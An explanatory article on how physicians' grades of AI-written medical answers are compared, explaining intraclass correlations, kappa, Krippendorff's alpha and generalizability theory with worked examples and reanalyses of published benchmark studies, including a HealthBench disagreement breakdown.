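# Inter-rater agreement in expert grading of AI outputs, and what moderate agreement means for medical benchmarks

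## How experts grade AI answers and how their agreement is measured

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different people, scoring the same thing independently, give it the same score. It matters in medical AI because researchers often have no answer key for what they want to test. They ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a clinical question, and doctors grade the few paragraphs it writes. Doctors who read the same answer frequently grade it differently. Studies summarize how closely the grades agree in one number, usually an intraclass correlation (ICC) or a kappa, which often falls in the range researchers call moderate. The meaning of that number depends on how the researchers collected the scores and which formula they used.

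### Why open-ended answers need expert graders

Many tests of medical models have been multiple-choice exams, which a computer can mark. These exams have become too easy. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical test sets in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They note that LLMs now routinely beat human performance on licensing exams, but that researchers know much less about how this carries over to clinical work. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than writing one. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which medical models' performance fell by 39% when the answer options were removed.

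Open answers are harder to mark because a good answer can be worded in many ways, and a single answer can name the correct diagnosis but give the wrong dose. Word-by-word matching against a reference answer therefore fails. Philipp and colleagues consider physicians' judgments costly but still necessary for setting the reference standard. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) add that comparison with a predefined answer does not fully capture whether advice fits the context and is usable in practice.

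### The usual set-up

A typical study puts a list of questions to several models. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* put 50 questions from the German guideline on oral cavity cancer to each of six models three times. Three reviewers scored all 900 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters graded 252 responses from six chatbots to 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease. Some researchers prefer a scale of 1 to 4, which has no neutral midpoint.

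In other studies, graders give a verdict instead of a score. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians label the answers of five models as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. All ten graded the same 200 questions. Two physicians graded each of the other 3,600, and the tenth added a vote if any answer still lacked a majority. The physicians saw a reference answer but did not discuss cases or train together beforehand, so the study measures how much doctors disagree when written guidelines are their only grading instructions.

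In HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations, a physician marks whether a model's answer meets a single written criterion, for example about referring an emergency or asking for missing context, instead of grading the answer as a whole. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Each scored item was one criterion applied to one answer, and the median item had only two graders.

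Careful studies blind their raters, which means hiding which model wrote an answer. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians first rated answers knowing which model had produced each one, then rated answers to new questions without knowing the source, with one answer by a human researcher among them. Two 2026 reviews found that many studies skip blinding. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found blinded assessors in only 8 of 31 studies, and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found no blinding in 24 of 31. Skipping it can distort agreement as well as scores, because raters who all expect one chatbot to be good may agree about it for that reason.

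Human grading is common, and panels are usually small. In *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a 2026 review of 40 studies, 33 compared the model with labels from human annotators, and 22 of those used clinicians. Yang, Ko and Woo looked only at studies with human evaluation and found 71. Twenty-two had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, 21 had six or more, and in three the number was unclear. Five-point scales were the most common, used in 24 studies. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also describes panels of two to five clinical experts as nearly universal. It is less clear how often studies report a coefficient of agreement, because Yang, Ko and Woo did not count this. They use "reliability" to mean whether people can trust an answer, which differs from the statistical sense used below.

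### A model of a single score

Statisticians treat each score as a sum of parts:

Xᵢᵣ = μ + qᵢ + lᵣ + eᵢᵣ

Xᵢᵣ is the score that rater r gives to item i, and μ is the overall mean. The item's true quality, qᵢ, is measured from that mean, and lᵣ is the rater's leniency, a consistent tendency to score higher or lower than colleagues. The residual eᵢᵣ contains everything else, including lapses of attention, different readings of the scale, and a rater's particular dislike of one answer. When each rater scores each item only once, nobody can separate a lapse from a dislike, because both appear only in eᵢᵣ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, develops a fuller model with separate terms for interactions between raters and what they grade, including one for a rater who treats a particular AI model unusually harshly.

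If the parts vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. Reliability is the share of that total that comes from real differences between the items:

reliability = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(l) + σ²(e)]

The ICC estimates this ratio. Its several versions differ in whether they treat one rater being more lenient than another as error, and in whether the result describes one rater or the average of several.

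Agreement is how close different raters' scores for the same item are, measured in units of the scale. It depends only on leniency and residual error, because an item's quality, qᵢ, is the same for all its raters. Reliability compares those errors with how much the items vary in quality. Raters can therefore give similar scores and still have low reliability if the answers they grade differ little in quality.

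Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. The model has no term for it. In the formula, "true quality" (qᵢ) is the average score an item would receive from a large population of similar raters, so any mistake they all share becomes part of the signal. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, whose readings are consistent but wrong. Inconsistent readings are no use either, so the chapter treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

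### Six answers, three raters

An invented example shows how the numbers arise. Three physicians score six answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 |

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave identical scores. Three raters make three pairs per answer, or 18 pairs in all, and 8 of them match, so raw agreement is 44%. No two physicians' scores for the same answer differ by more than one point, so agreement within one point is 100%.

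The variance ratio gives a less flattering result. Take each score, remove the answer's mean and the rater's leniency, and the leftovers have a variance of 0.200 (the sum of their squares, 2.0, divided by 10 degrees of freedom). The six answer means have a variance of 0.178, but some of that is luck, since averages of three noisy scores would differ a little even if all six answers were equally good. Luck accounts for 0.200 / 3 = 0.067, which leaves 0.111 for real differences in quality. The same correction for the three rater means, 0.111 minus 0.200 / 6, leaves 0.078 for leniency. The ratio is then

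0.111 / (0.111 + 0.078 + 0.200) = 0.29

Less than a third of the variation in these scores reflects differences between the answers. Suppose that E and F had been bad answers and every physician had scored both two points lower. The gaps between the physicians' scores would be the same, so raw agreement would still be 44% and agreement within one point still 100%. But the variance between items would rise to 1.98 and the ratio to 0.88. The ratio would rise only because the answers were easier to tell apart, even though the physicians were no better at grading.

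Real panels produce the same pattern. In *MedTutor*, Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to score AI-written teaching material from 1 to 5. The radiologists were within one point of each other 94% of the time on educational texts from the model Llama 3.3, and 96% of the time on textbook summaries from another model, MedGemma. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance, was −0.23 for the Llama texts and 0.63 for the MedGemma summaries. Exact agreement differed less, at 50% and 66%. Jang and colleagues describe merging the five points into three levels before calculating alpha, so the alphas and the percentages may not be based on quite the same scores. They interpret the negative alpha as systematic disagreement, but with only 50 cases, and perhaps little spread among them, it could also have fallen below zero by chance.

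### Coefficients for categories, incomplete data and rankings

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort items into unordered categories, such as correct and incorrect. Let pₒ be the observed share of items on which they agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, at his or her own usual rates. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For more than two raters, researchers either use Fleiss' kappa, which pools all the pairs, or average the pairwise values, as Philipp and colleagues did when they reported 0.612 for correctness. For ordered categories, weighted kappa penalises a gap of three points more than a gap of one. With squared gaps as the penalty it estimates the ICC, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out.

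The correction for chance has a large effect when one category dominates. If scores of 4 or 5 in the table count as acceptable and lower scores as unacceptable, Raters 2 and 3 agree on five of the six answers, and so do Raters 1 and 2. For Raters 2 and 3, pₑ is 0.61 and kappa is 0.57. But Rater 1 accepted every answer, so for Raters 1 and 2, pₑ is 0.83, the same as pₒ, and kappa is 0. HealthBench has a milder version of this problem. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians split on 22.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time. If every case had exactly two graders, raw agreement would be 77.5%, chance agreement about 65%, and kappa roughly 0.36. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, the evaluators agreed on diagnosis for all 120 responses, but kappa was undefined because every response fell into a single category and the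 formula divided zero by zero.

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is a response to this for two raters and two categories. It fixes chance agreement at one half, whatever labels the raters actually favour:

PABAK = 2pₒ − 1

Both pairs of raters above have a PABAK of 0.67. However, PABAK contains no information beyond raw agreement, and it can be high simply because one rater accepts every answer and the other accepts nearly every answer. Another option is to report the raw percentage agreement alongside the chance-corrected coefficient. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), in which trained medical students graded replies to patients' questions, reports raw agreement and agreement on two-way verdicts alongside Fleiss' kappa. Readers can then see whether a low kappa comes from frequent disagreement or from most answers receiving the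 same label.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, any type of scale and incomplete data. The last property matters in designs where each physician grades only some of the questions. Alpha compares two quantities:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, using match or mismatch for categories and squared difference for numerical scores. With squared differences, the six answers give Dₒ = 0.56, Dₑ = 0.71 and an alpha of 0.21. Philipp and colleagues obtained almost the same alpha, 0.208, when their physicians rated the difficulty of questions as easy, medium or hard. The same physicians agreed far better on whether an answer was correct.

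Kendall's W suits rankings, for instance when each rater puts the answers of several models in order from best to worst. Add up the ranks that each item receives from all the raters, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. For m raters and n items,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 when all the raters rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the rank totals are all equal. With a correction for ties, which shrinks the denominator, W for the six answers is 0.58. This is much higher than the ICC of 0.29 on the same scores, but W isn't corrected for chance. If m raters rank at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.33 for three raters. Leniency doesn't affect W either, because a physician who scores every answer one point lower still ranks them in the same order.

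## What a moderate intraclass correlation says

The ICC of 0.29 for the three invented physicians is one of several values their 18 scores can produce, because the coefficient has several forms. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) describe six in *Intraclass Correlations* and give guidelines for choosing among them. Koo and Li (2016) count ten in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, and ask researchers to state which one they used because each rests on different assumptions. The forms can give very different values for the same scores, so a published "moderate" ICC may come from raters who agree closely or hardly at all.

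### Three choices that fix the value

The choice of model depends on which raters scored which items. In a one-way model, each item has its own set of raters, so a rater's leniency can't be separated from the residual error and is counted as part of it. In a two-way model, the same raters score every item, so the researcher can estimate how lenient each of them is.

A two-way model leaves open whether leniency counts as error. Under absolute agreement it does, and the ratio is the one given earlier, with σ²(l) in the denominator. Under consistency the researcher drops that term:

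consistency = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(e)]

If one physician always scores exactly one point below another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. Consistency is enough when the same physicians grade every model and only the models' ranking matters, because a strict grader is strict with every model. Absolute agreement matters when the claim is about the score itself, for example that a chatbot's answers average 4 out of 5 for accuracy.

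Researchers also choose whether to report the reliability of one rater's score or of the mean of k raters' scores. The mean is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. The average-rater ICC is right for a study that analyses panel means, and the single-rater ICC is right for a setting where one doctor will check each answer.

In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, the first figure in the brackets gives the model and the second gives the number of raters. ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) treat the raters as a random sample from a larger population and measure absolute agreement. ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) treat them as the only raters of interest and measure consistency. In 1996, McGraw and Wong separated the choice between sample and whole population from the choice between absolute agreement (A) and consistency (C), so ICC(C,1) has the same value as ICC(3,1). The first choice affects which raters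 the result applies to, but not how it is calculated. Anyone who wants a benchmark's scores to hold for doctors outside the panel is treating the panel as a sample.

### Six values from one set of scores

The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the example Shrout and Fleiss used, in which four raters score six subjects. The scores run from 1 to 10. The raters' averages are 7.67, 2.50, 4.33 and 6.67, so the most generous rater scores about five points higher on average than the strictest. The raters still broadly agree on how the subjects rank, and all four give Subject 5 their highest or joint highest score.

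All six ICCs come from four mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom:

- B, between items, is 11.24. It equals the variance of the item means multiplied by the number of raters.
- R, between raters, is 32.49. It equals the variance of the rater means multiplied by the number of items.
- E, the residual, is 1.02. It is what remains after removing each item's mean and each rater's leniency.
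- W, within items, is 6.26. It combines R and E, for designs that cannot separate them.

With n items and k raters, the formulas give these values for Shrout and Fleiss's data and for the six AI answers that three physicians scored.

| Form | Formula | Shrout and Fleiss's data | Six AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | (B − W) / [B + (k − 1)W] | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ICC(2,1) | (B − E) / [B + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n] | 0.29 | 0.29 |
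| ICC(3,1) | (B − E) / [B + (k − 1)E] | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| ICC(1,k) | (B − W) / B | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| ICC(2,k) | (B − E) / [B + (R − E)/n] | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| ICC(3,k) | (B − E) / B | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Shrout and Fleiss's 24 scores give ICCs from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on which form is used. Their data and the three physicians' scores both have an ICC(2,1) of 0.29, but for different reasons. In Shrout and Fleiss's data, differences in rater leniency make up 59% of the total variance and residual error only 12%, so subtracting each rater's average would remove most of the disagreement. Among the physicians, leniency makes up 20% and residual error 51%, so the same correction would remove much less. Reporting ICC(3,1) alongside ICC(2,1) lets readers tell these situations apart.

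### From a panel's reliability to one rater's

A formula that Spearman and Brown published independently in 1910 links the single-rater and average-rater forms. Let σ²(err) be whatever counts as error, with or without leniency. Averaging k raters leaves the differences between items alone and divides the error variance by k, provided that the raters' errors are independent:

R_k = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(err)/k]

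Dividing top and bottom by the total variance of a single score replaces σ²(q) with r, the single-rater ICC, and σ²(err) with 1 − r. Multiplying both by k then gives

R_k = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r]

and solving for r gives the inverse,

r = R_k / [k − (k − 1) R_k]

The inverse lets a reader recover the single-rater value from a paper that reports only the panel's. It assumes that the raters are interchangeable.

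Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, asked 26 anaesthesiologists and trainees at a Canadian academic centre to rate GPT-4's answers to ten common questions from patients, such as whether epidurals are dangerous. GPT-4 answered each question twice, with and without an introductory sentence, and the raters scored every answer from 1 to 5. For correctness, with the two versions combined, ICC(3,k) was 0.64, which Werry and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. For one rater the inverse formula gives

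r = 0.64 / (26 − 25 × 0.64) = 0.064

A single-rater ICC is roughly the correlation to expect between two raters' scores, so the scores that two of these anaesthesiologists gave the same answers would hardly correlate. The 0.64 is the correlation to expect between this panel's mean scores and those of another panel of 26 similar people. Werry and colleagues calculated it to see whether the median ratings reflected broad consensus or divergent opinion. The average-rater form is a poor choice for that purpose because, with enough raters, it approaches 1 however much individuals differ, as long as they share a slight tendency to prefer the same answers.

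The ICC of 0.06 doesn't show that the anaesthesiologists gave wildly different marks, either. The median for correctness was between 3 and 4 for every answer, so the answers differed little and the raters had little ranking to agree on. ICC(3,k) also doesn't measure how lenient the raters were, although the main conclusion, that the answers were "good" to "very good", depends on that. A stricter department could give lower marks and produce the same ICC.

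In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate 90 answers, one from each of three models to each of 30 posts on a public medical forum. The physicians did not know which model wrote each answer. Their ICC(2,k) was 0.49, again described as moderate, and the inverse formula gives 0.16 for one physician. Ten laypeople rated the same answers for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether the advice was practical. Their ICC(2,k) was 0.50, and Afolabi and colleagues call the two groups similar. But the laypeople's figure is for the average of twice as many raters, and the same formula gives only 0.09 for one layperson.

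*Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports an ICC of 0.64, but for a single rater rather than the mean of 26 anaesthesiologists. Three specialists scored 120 answers from six models about this rare autoimmune disease of the optic nerves and spinal cord. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.640 for one specialist and 0.842 for the mean of three, as the formula predicts. With 26 equally reliable specialists, the ICC for the mean would have been 0.98. The specialists had trained together with a manual of examples, which may have helped, but the two panels also graded different answers to different questions, so the gap between their single-rater ICCs of 0.64 and 0.06 doesn't measure a difference in skill.

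*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) also reports both forms. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which language models played both counsellor and client. For empathy, ICC(2,1) was 0.20 and ICC(2,k) was 0.79. However, the second figure assumes k = 15, and each session had only eight to ten raters. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that their average-rater values only describe an incomplete table of ratings and do not estimate the reliability of the session means. With nine raters, the formula gives 0.69. Even that is approximate, because different experts scored different client profiles, so a session's mean partly depends on who scored it.

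Converting everything to the same number of raters makes the studies easier to compare.

| Ratings | Reported average-rater ICC | One rater | Mean of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werry and colleagues, correctness | 0.64 (26 raters) | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople | 0.50 (10 raters) | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Afolabi and colleagues, physicians | 0.49 (5 raters) | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues, empathy | 0.79 (for 15 raters) | 0.20 | 0.43 |
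| Li and colleagues, accuracy | 0.84 (3 raters) | 0.64 | 0.84 |

By the same formula, Afolabi and colleagues would need about 16 physicians of the same kind to reach an average-rater ICC of 0.75, and Werry and colleagues would need about 44 anaesthesiologists.

### Where the word "moderate" comes from

Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.50 poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. The psychologists Cicchetti and Sparrow have no "moderate" category. They call an ICC below 0.40 poor, from 0.40 to 0.59 fair, from 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. For kappa, many researchers follow the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Some authors apply these kappa labels to ICCs as well.

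| Coefficient | Koo and Li | Cicchetti and Sparrow | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | poor | fair | moderate |
| 0.64 | moderate | good | substantial |
| 0.78 | good | excellent | substantial |
| 0.84 | good | excellent | almost perfect |

Afolabi and colleagues call an intraclass correlation of 0.49 moderate, but it is poor on Koo and Li's scale. MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models, calls 0.47 good.

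None of these cut-offs came from a study of what happens when people rely on ratings of a given quality. Landis and Koch introduced theirs in 1977 to discuss one example, in which two neurologists had classified patients for multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions arbitrary. Cicchetti and Sparrow were judging items in scales of adaptive behaviour, meaning everyday practical and social skills. Koo and Li offered a rule of thumb that assumes at least 30 varied items and at least three raters, according to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*. The ten anaesthesia answers and the 18 counselling sessions both fall short of that number of items. According to the same guide, there is also no standard acceptable ICC value.

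The labels also change with the number of raters, since the bands are the same for single-rater and average-rater ICCs. For the same specialists, Li and colleagues call the single-rater values (0.535 to 0.759) moderate to good and the corresponding three-rater values (0.775 to 0.904) excellent. Authors also mix up the schemes. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a paper on a collection of voice recordings, calls an ICC of 0.751 "good", which matches Koo and Li's bands, but then credits them with Cicchetti and Sparrow's bands, under which 0.751 is excellent.

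### What a confidence interval does to the label

An ICC from a sample of answers is an estimate, and Koo and Li recommend judging reliability by its 95% confidence interval. For correctness without the introductory sentence, Werry and colleagues report an ICC(3,k) of 0.65, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.90. On Koo and Li's scale, that interval runs from poor through moderate to the top of good. For coherence, the estimate was 0.41, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.83. The population ICC is a ratio of variances and cannot be negative, so a lower limit below zero means that the ratings are compatible with no dependable differences between the answers.

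The intervals are wide because there were only ten answers. ICC(3,k) equals 1 − E/B, where E is the residual mean square and B is the mean square between answers. With 26 raters, E has 225 degrees of freedom and is fairly precise, but B has only nine. For a given ICC, recruiting more anaesthesiologists would hardly narrow the interval, but adding answers would. With 100 answers instead of ten, the same estimate of 0.65 would have an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.74. Werry and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their sample size to estimate average scores, not ICCs, and that the ICC estimates are somewhat underpowered.

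The Spearman-Brown inverse can also be applied to both ends of an interval. It converts the anaesthesiology panel's interval of 0.24 to 0.90 into 0.01 to 0.26 for a single anaesthesiologist. One member's reliability is therefore low across the whole interval, even though the panel's could be anything from poor to good. The intervals for the physicians rating forum answers are narrower because there were 90 items. They run from 0.37 to 0.59 for the panel and from 0.11 to 0.22 for one physician.

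### From reliability to points on the scale

An ICC has no units, so it doesn't show how far a score is likely to be off. The standard error of measurement (SEM) does. Since 1 − ICC is the share of the variance that comes from error,

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. For a single-rater ICC it must be the standard deviation of individual scores, and for an average-rater ICC that of the panel means. If errors follow a roughly normal distribution, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 SEMs of the item's true quality.

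Li and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of each model's accuracy scores, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.46 across all 360 scores. With a single-rater ICC of 0.64, the SEM is 0.46 × √(1 − 0.64), or 0.28 points, so one specialist's accuracy score is uncertain by about half a point either way. Averaging three specialists' scores reduces the SEM to 0.28/√3, or 0.16 points, and the margin to about 0.3 points.

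The counselling experts' empathy scores had a standard deviation of about 1.0 and a single-rater ICC of 0.20, which gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of about 0.9. If one expert gives a session 3 out of 5 for empathy, its true quality on this scale could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.2 to 4.8, so the reader learns almost nothing about the session from that score. The mean of nine experts' scores has an SEM of 0.3 and a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to separate a weak session from a strong one.

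A higher ICC doesn't always come with a smaller SEM. In the study by Li and colleagues, completeness had the highest single-rater ICC, 0.76, compared with 0.68 for safety. But the SEM was about 0.31 points for completeness and only 0.14 for safety, because nearly all the safety scores were 4 and the specialists had little room to differ. In the invented example, the two bad answers raise the ICC from 0.29 to 0.88, but the SEM stays at 0.53 points.

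The SEM averages error over the whole scale, but errors are probably smaller near the top, where no rater can give more than 5. A single SEM may therefore understate the errors on the worst answers, which are the errors that matter most for safety.

### Details to find before interpreting an ICC

*Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), a paper on how health researchers use the statistic, observes that many publications give too little detail about it. According to the summary in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li ask researchers to report the coefficient's value, confidence interval and model, whether it describes single or averaged scores, and whether it measures absolute agreement or consistency. A reader who also knows the number of raters per item can convert between the single-rater and average-rater forms, and can calculate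 the standard error of measurement if the standard deviation is given.

Even when a paper states which form of ICC it used, the statement may be wrong. In *A Supervised Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Lifestyle Management*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 50 answers for prostate cancer patients. For pairs of experts, they report an ICC(3,k) of 0.33 to 0.43, which they call moderate, and Pearson correlations of 0.39 to 0.47. If two raters' scores are equally spread out, ICC(3,1) equals the Pearson correlation, and averaging the two raters should raise it to between 0.57 and 0.64. Unequal spread could lower the result, but one expert's scores in each pair would have to be at least three times as spread out as the other's, and three experts cannot all differ from one another by that much. The published values are more likely to be single-rater ICCs, or to count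 differences in leniency between raters as error. For the two language models that graded answers in the same study, the ICCs and correlations have the expected relationship.

The meaning of an ICC also depends on what the researchers counted as an item. Ren and Sun (2026), in *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, report an ICC(C,1) of 0.68 with an interval of 0.67 to 0.69. Four experts scored 360 responses on 11 scales. Ren and Sun apparently treated every scale for every response as a separate item, because the interval is as narrow as 3,960 items would give. With 360 items, it would be about 0.64 to 0.72. Pooling the scales can also inflate the ICC. Typical scores were around 2 for specialized vocabulary, around 4 for most other scales, and 7 to 9 for satisfaction, which had a ten-point scale. Unless Ren and Sun rescaled the scores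 first, some of the variation between items is just the difference between a five-point and a ten-point scale. Afolabi and colleagues give only one ICC for physicians' ratings of qualities as different as logical consistency and potential harm, so a reader cannot tell whether the physicians agreed about harm.

A reader also needs to know whether the items came from one model or several, because an ICC calculated separately for each model leaves out the differences between models.

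The "raters" in an ICC can also be repeated outputs from a language model. Besides the ICCs for their 26 anaesthesiologists, Werry and colleagues report values of 0.42 to 0.65 for the consistency of ChatGPT's answers when they repeated or reworded a prompt. Kiuchi and colleagues report ICCs for language models that scored the same session three times. These values measure how repeatable a model's output is, and a model with a high ICC can still give scores that differ from the experts' by more than a point.

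## What makes experts disagree about the same answer, and what reduces it

An ICC separates real differences between answers from error, but it doesn't show where the error comes from, which anyone trying to reduce it needs to know. For example, asking a strict physician to be more lenient won't help if the physicians disagree because the question left out the patient's age.

### Four sources of disagreement

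Leniency is the easiest source of disagreement to spot. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how language models responded, day by day, to a user with worsening delusions. One rater's average score for how far the model had recognised the problem was 2.47, while the others' averages were between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between this rater and the others, but 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. The researchers used the median of the four scores, which one high scorer barely affects. A rater can also be lenient on only one criterion, and the same rater's average for how well the models educated the user was close to the middle of the group.

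A rater may also react to a particular answer differently from colleagues. A cardiologist who once saw a drug harm a patient may mark down an answer that recommends it, while grading everything else as the others do. Subtracting each rater's average score doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, because the cardiologist isn't strict in general.

Raters are also inconsistent over time. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded six answers at the start of the study and again at the end. When grading whole answers, they repeated their verdict 97% of the time on correctness and 86% on relevance, but only 47% of the time (17 of 36 repeats) on whether the answer communicated risks. With three possible verdicts, guessing would have produced a match about a third of the time.

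Unclear questions and criteria lead raters to grade different things. If a question doesn't mention whether the patient is pregnant, one physician may assume that she isn't and accept a drug that another physician rejects. A vague criterion has the same effect. In the delusions study, the single-rater ICC was 0.82 for recognising the problem but 0.28 for psychoeducation (explaining mental illness to the user). The raters and replies were the same, so the gap must come from the criteria. Either raters understood the first criterion better, or the replies differed more on it. The model of a single score has no separate term for unclear wording, which appears instead as raters' particular reactions to particular answers or, if a physician resolves the ambiguity differently on different days, as inconsistency.

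### Estimating each share

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the ICC to several sources of error. Researchers name an object of measurement, such as an AI answer, and the facets, or conditions that could have been different, such as the rater or the day. A generalizability study (G study) estimates a variance for each facet and each combination of facets. A decision study (D study) uses those variances to predict how reliable the scores would be with a different number of raters or occasions. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the objects of measurement were students, and the facets were writing tasks and human or AI raters. The researchers treated both as random samples because they wanted conclusions that would hold for other tasks and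 raters.

Suppose that k physicians each grade every answer on m separate occasions. Leaving out any general effect of the occasion, a score is then

Xᵢᵣₒ = μ + qᵢ + lᵣ + aᵢᵣ + eᵢᵣₒ

The old residual now has two parts. aᵢᵣ is rater r's particular reaction to answer i, which stays the same from one occasion to the next, and eᵢᵣₒ is inconsistency. The generalizability coefficient for the mean score is

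G = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(a)/k + σ²(e)/(km)]

G omits leniency because it describes how well the scores rank the answers. A second coefficient, the index of dependability (Φ), includes it by adding σ²(l)/k to the denominator. If each physician grades each answer only once, G equals ICC(3,k) and Φ equals ICC(2,k).

The three invented physicians from earlier had a residual variance of 0.200 and an ICC(3,k) of 0.63. If each of them regraded all six answers a few weeks later, G would rise to 0.77 if the residual was entirely inconsistency. If it was entirely particular reactions, G would stay at 0.63, and only more physicians would help. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, replaced a single ICC with this kind of analysis to show whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

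A design with one score per combination can't make this distinction. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 automated essay scores and estimated 15 components of variance, but could not separate the most complex interaction from pure error.

### What the HealthBench decomposition found

Borgohain and Mariathas used this approach to study disagreement in HealthBench, where 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. The main statistical model has a term for the physician and a term for the criterion, and the residual contains all remaining variation.

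| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share reflects how physicians differ in leniency. It is small, and removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's share reflects that answers meet some criteria more often than others, which can happen even when physicians agree perfectly. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

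Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for something that would explain the residual disagreement and found little. HealthBench's own labels for theme and type of criterion did not reduce it. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for more of a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement, but the tested features of wording and length explained only about 1% of it. A classifier that used numerical representations of the full text predicted disagreement no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. They equate the residual with what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* calls pattern noise (a rater's particular reactions to certain cases) and occasion noise (a rater's inconsistency from one occasion to another).

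However, the residual can't all be disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between those answers also goes into the residual.

The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no judgments coded as 1 and 0, the variance among physicians grading the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree. That rate is 22.5%, so the variance is 0.1125, or 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. The other 38% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree. Separating leniency from the rest of the 62%, and the criterion's share from the rest of the 38%, gives four components.

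| Source | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 16% |
| Differences between answers judged on the same criterion | 22% |
| Leniency | 2% |
| Particular reactions, inconsistency and unclear wording | 60% |

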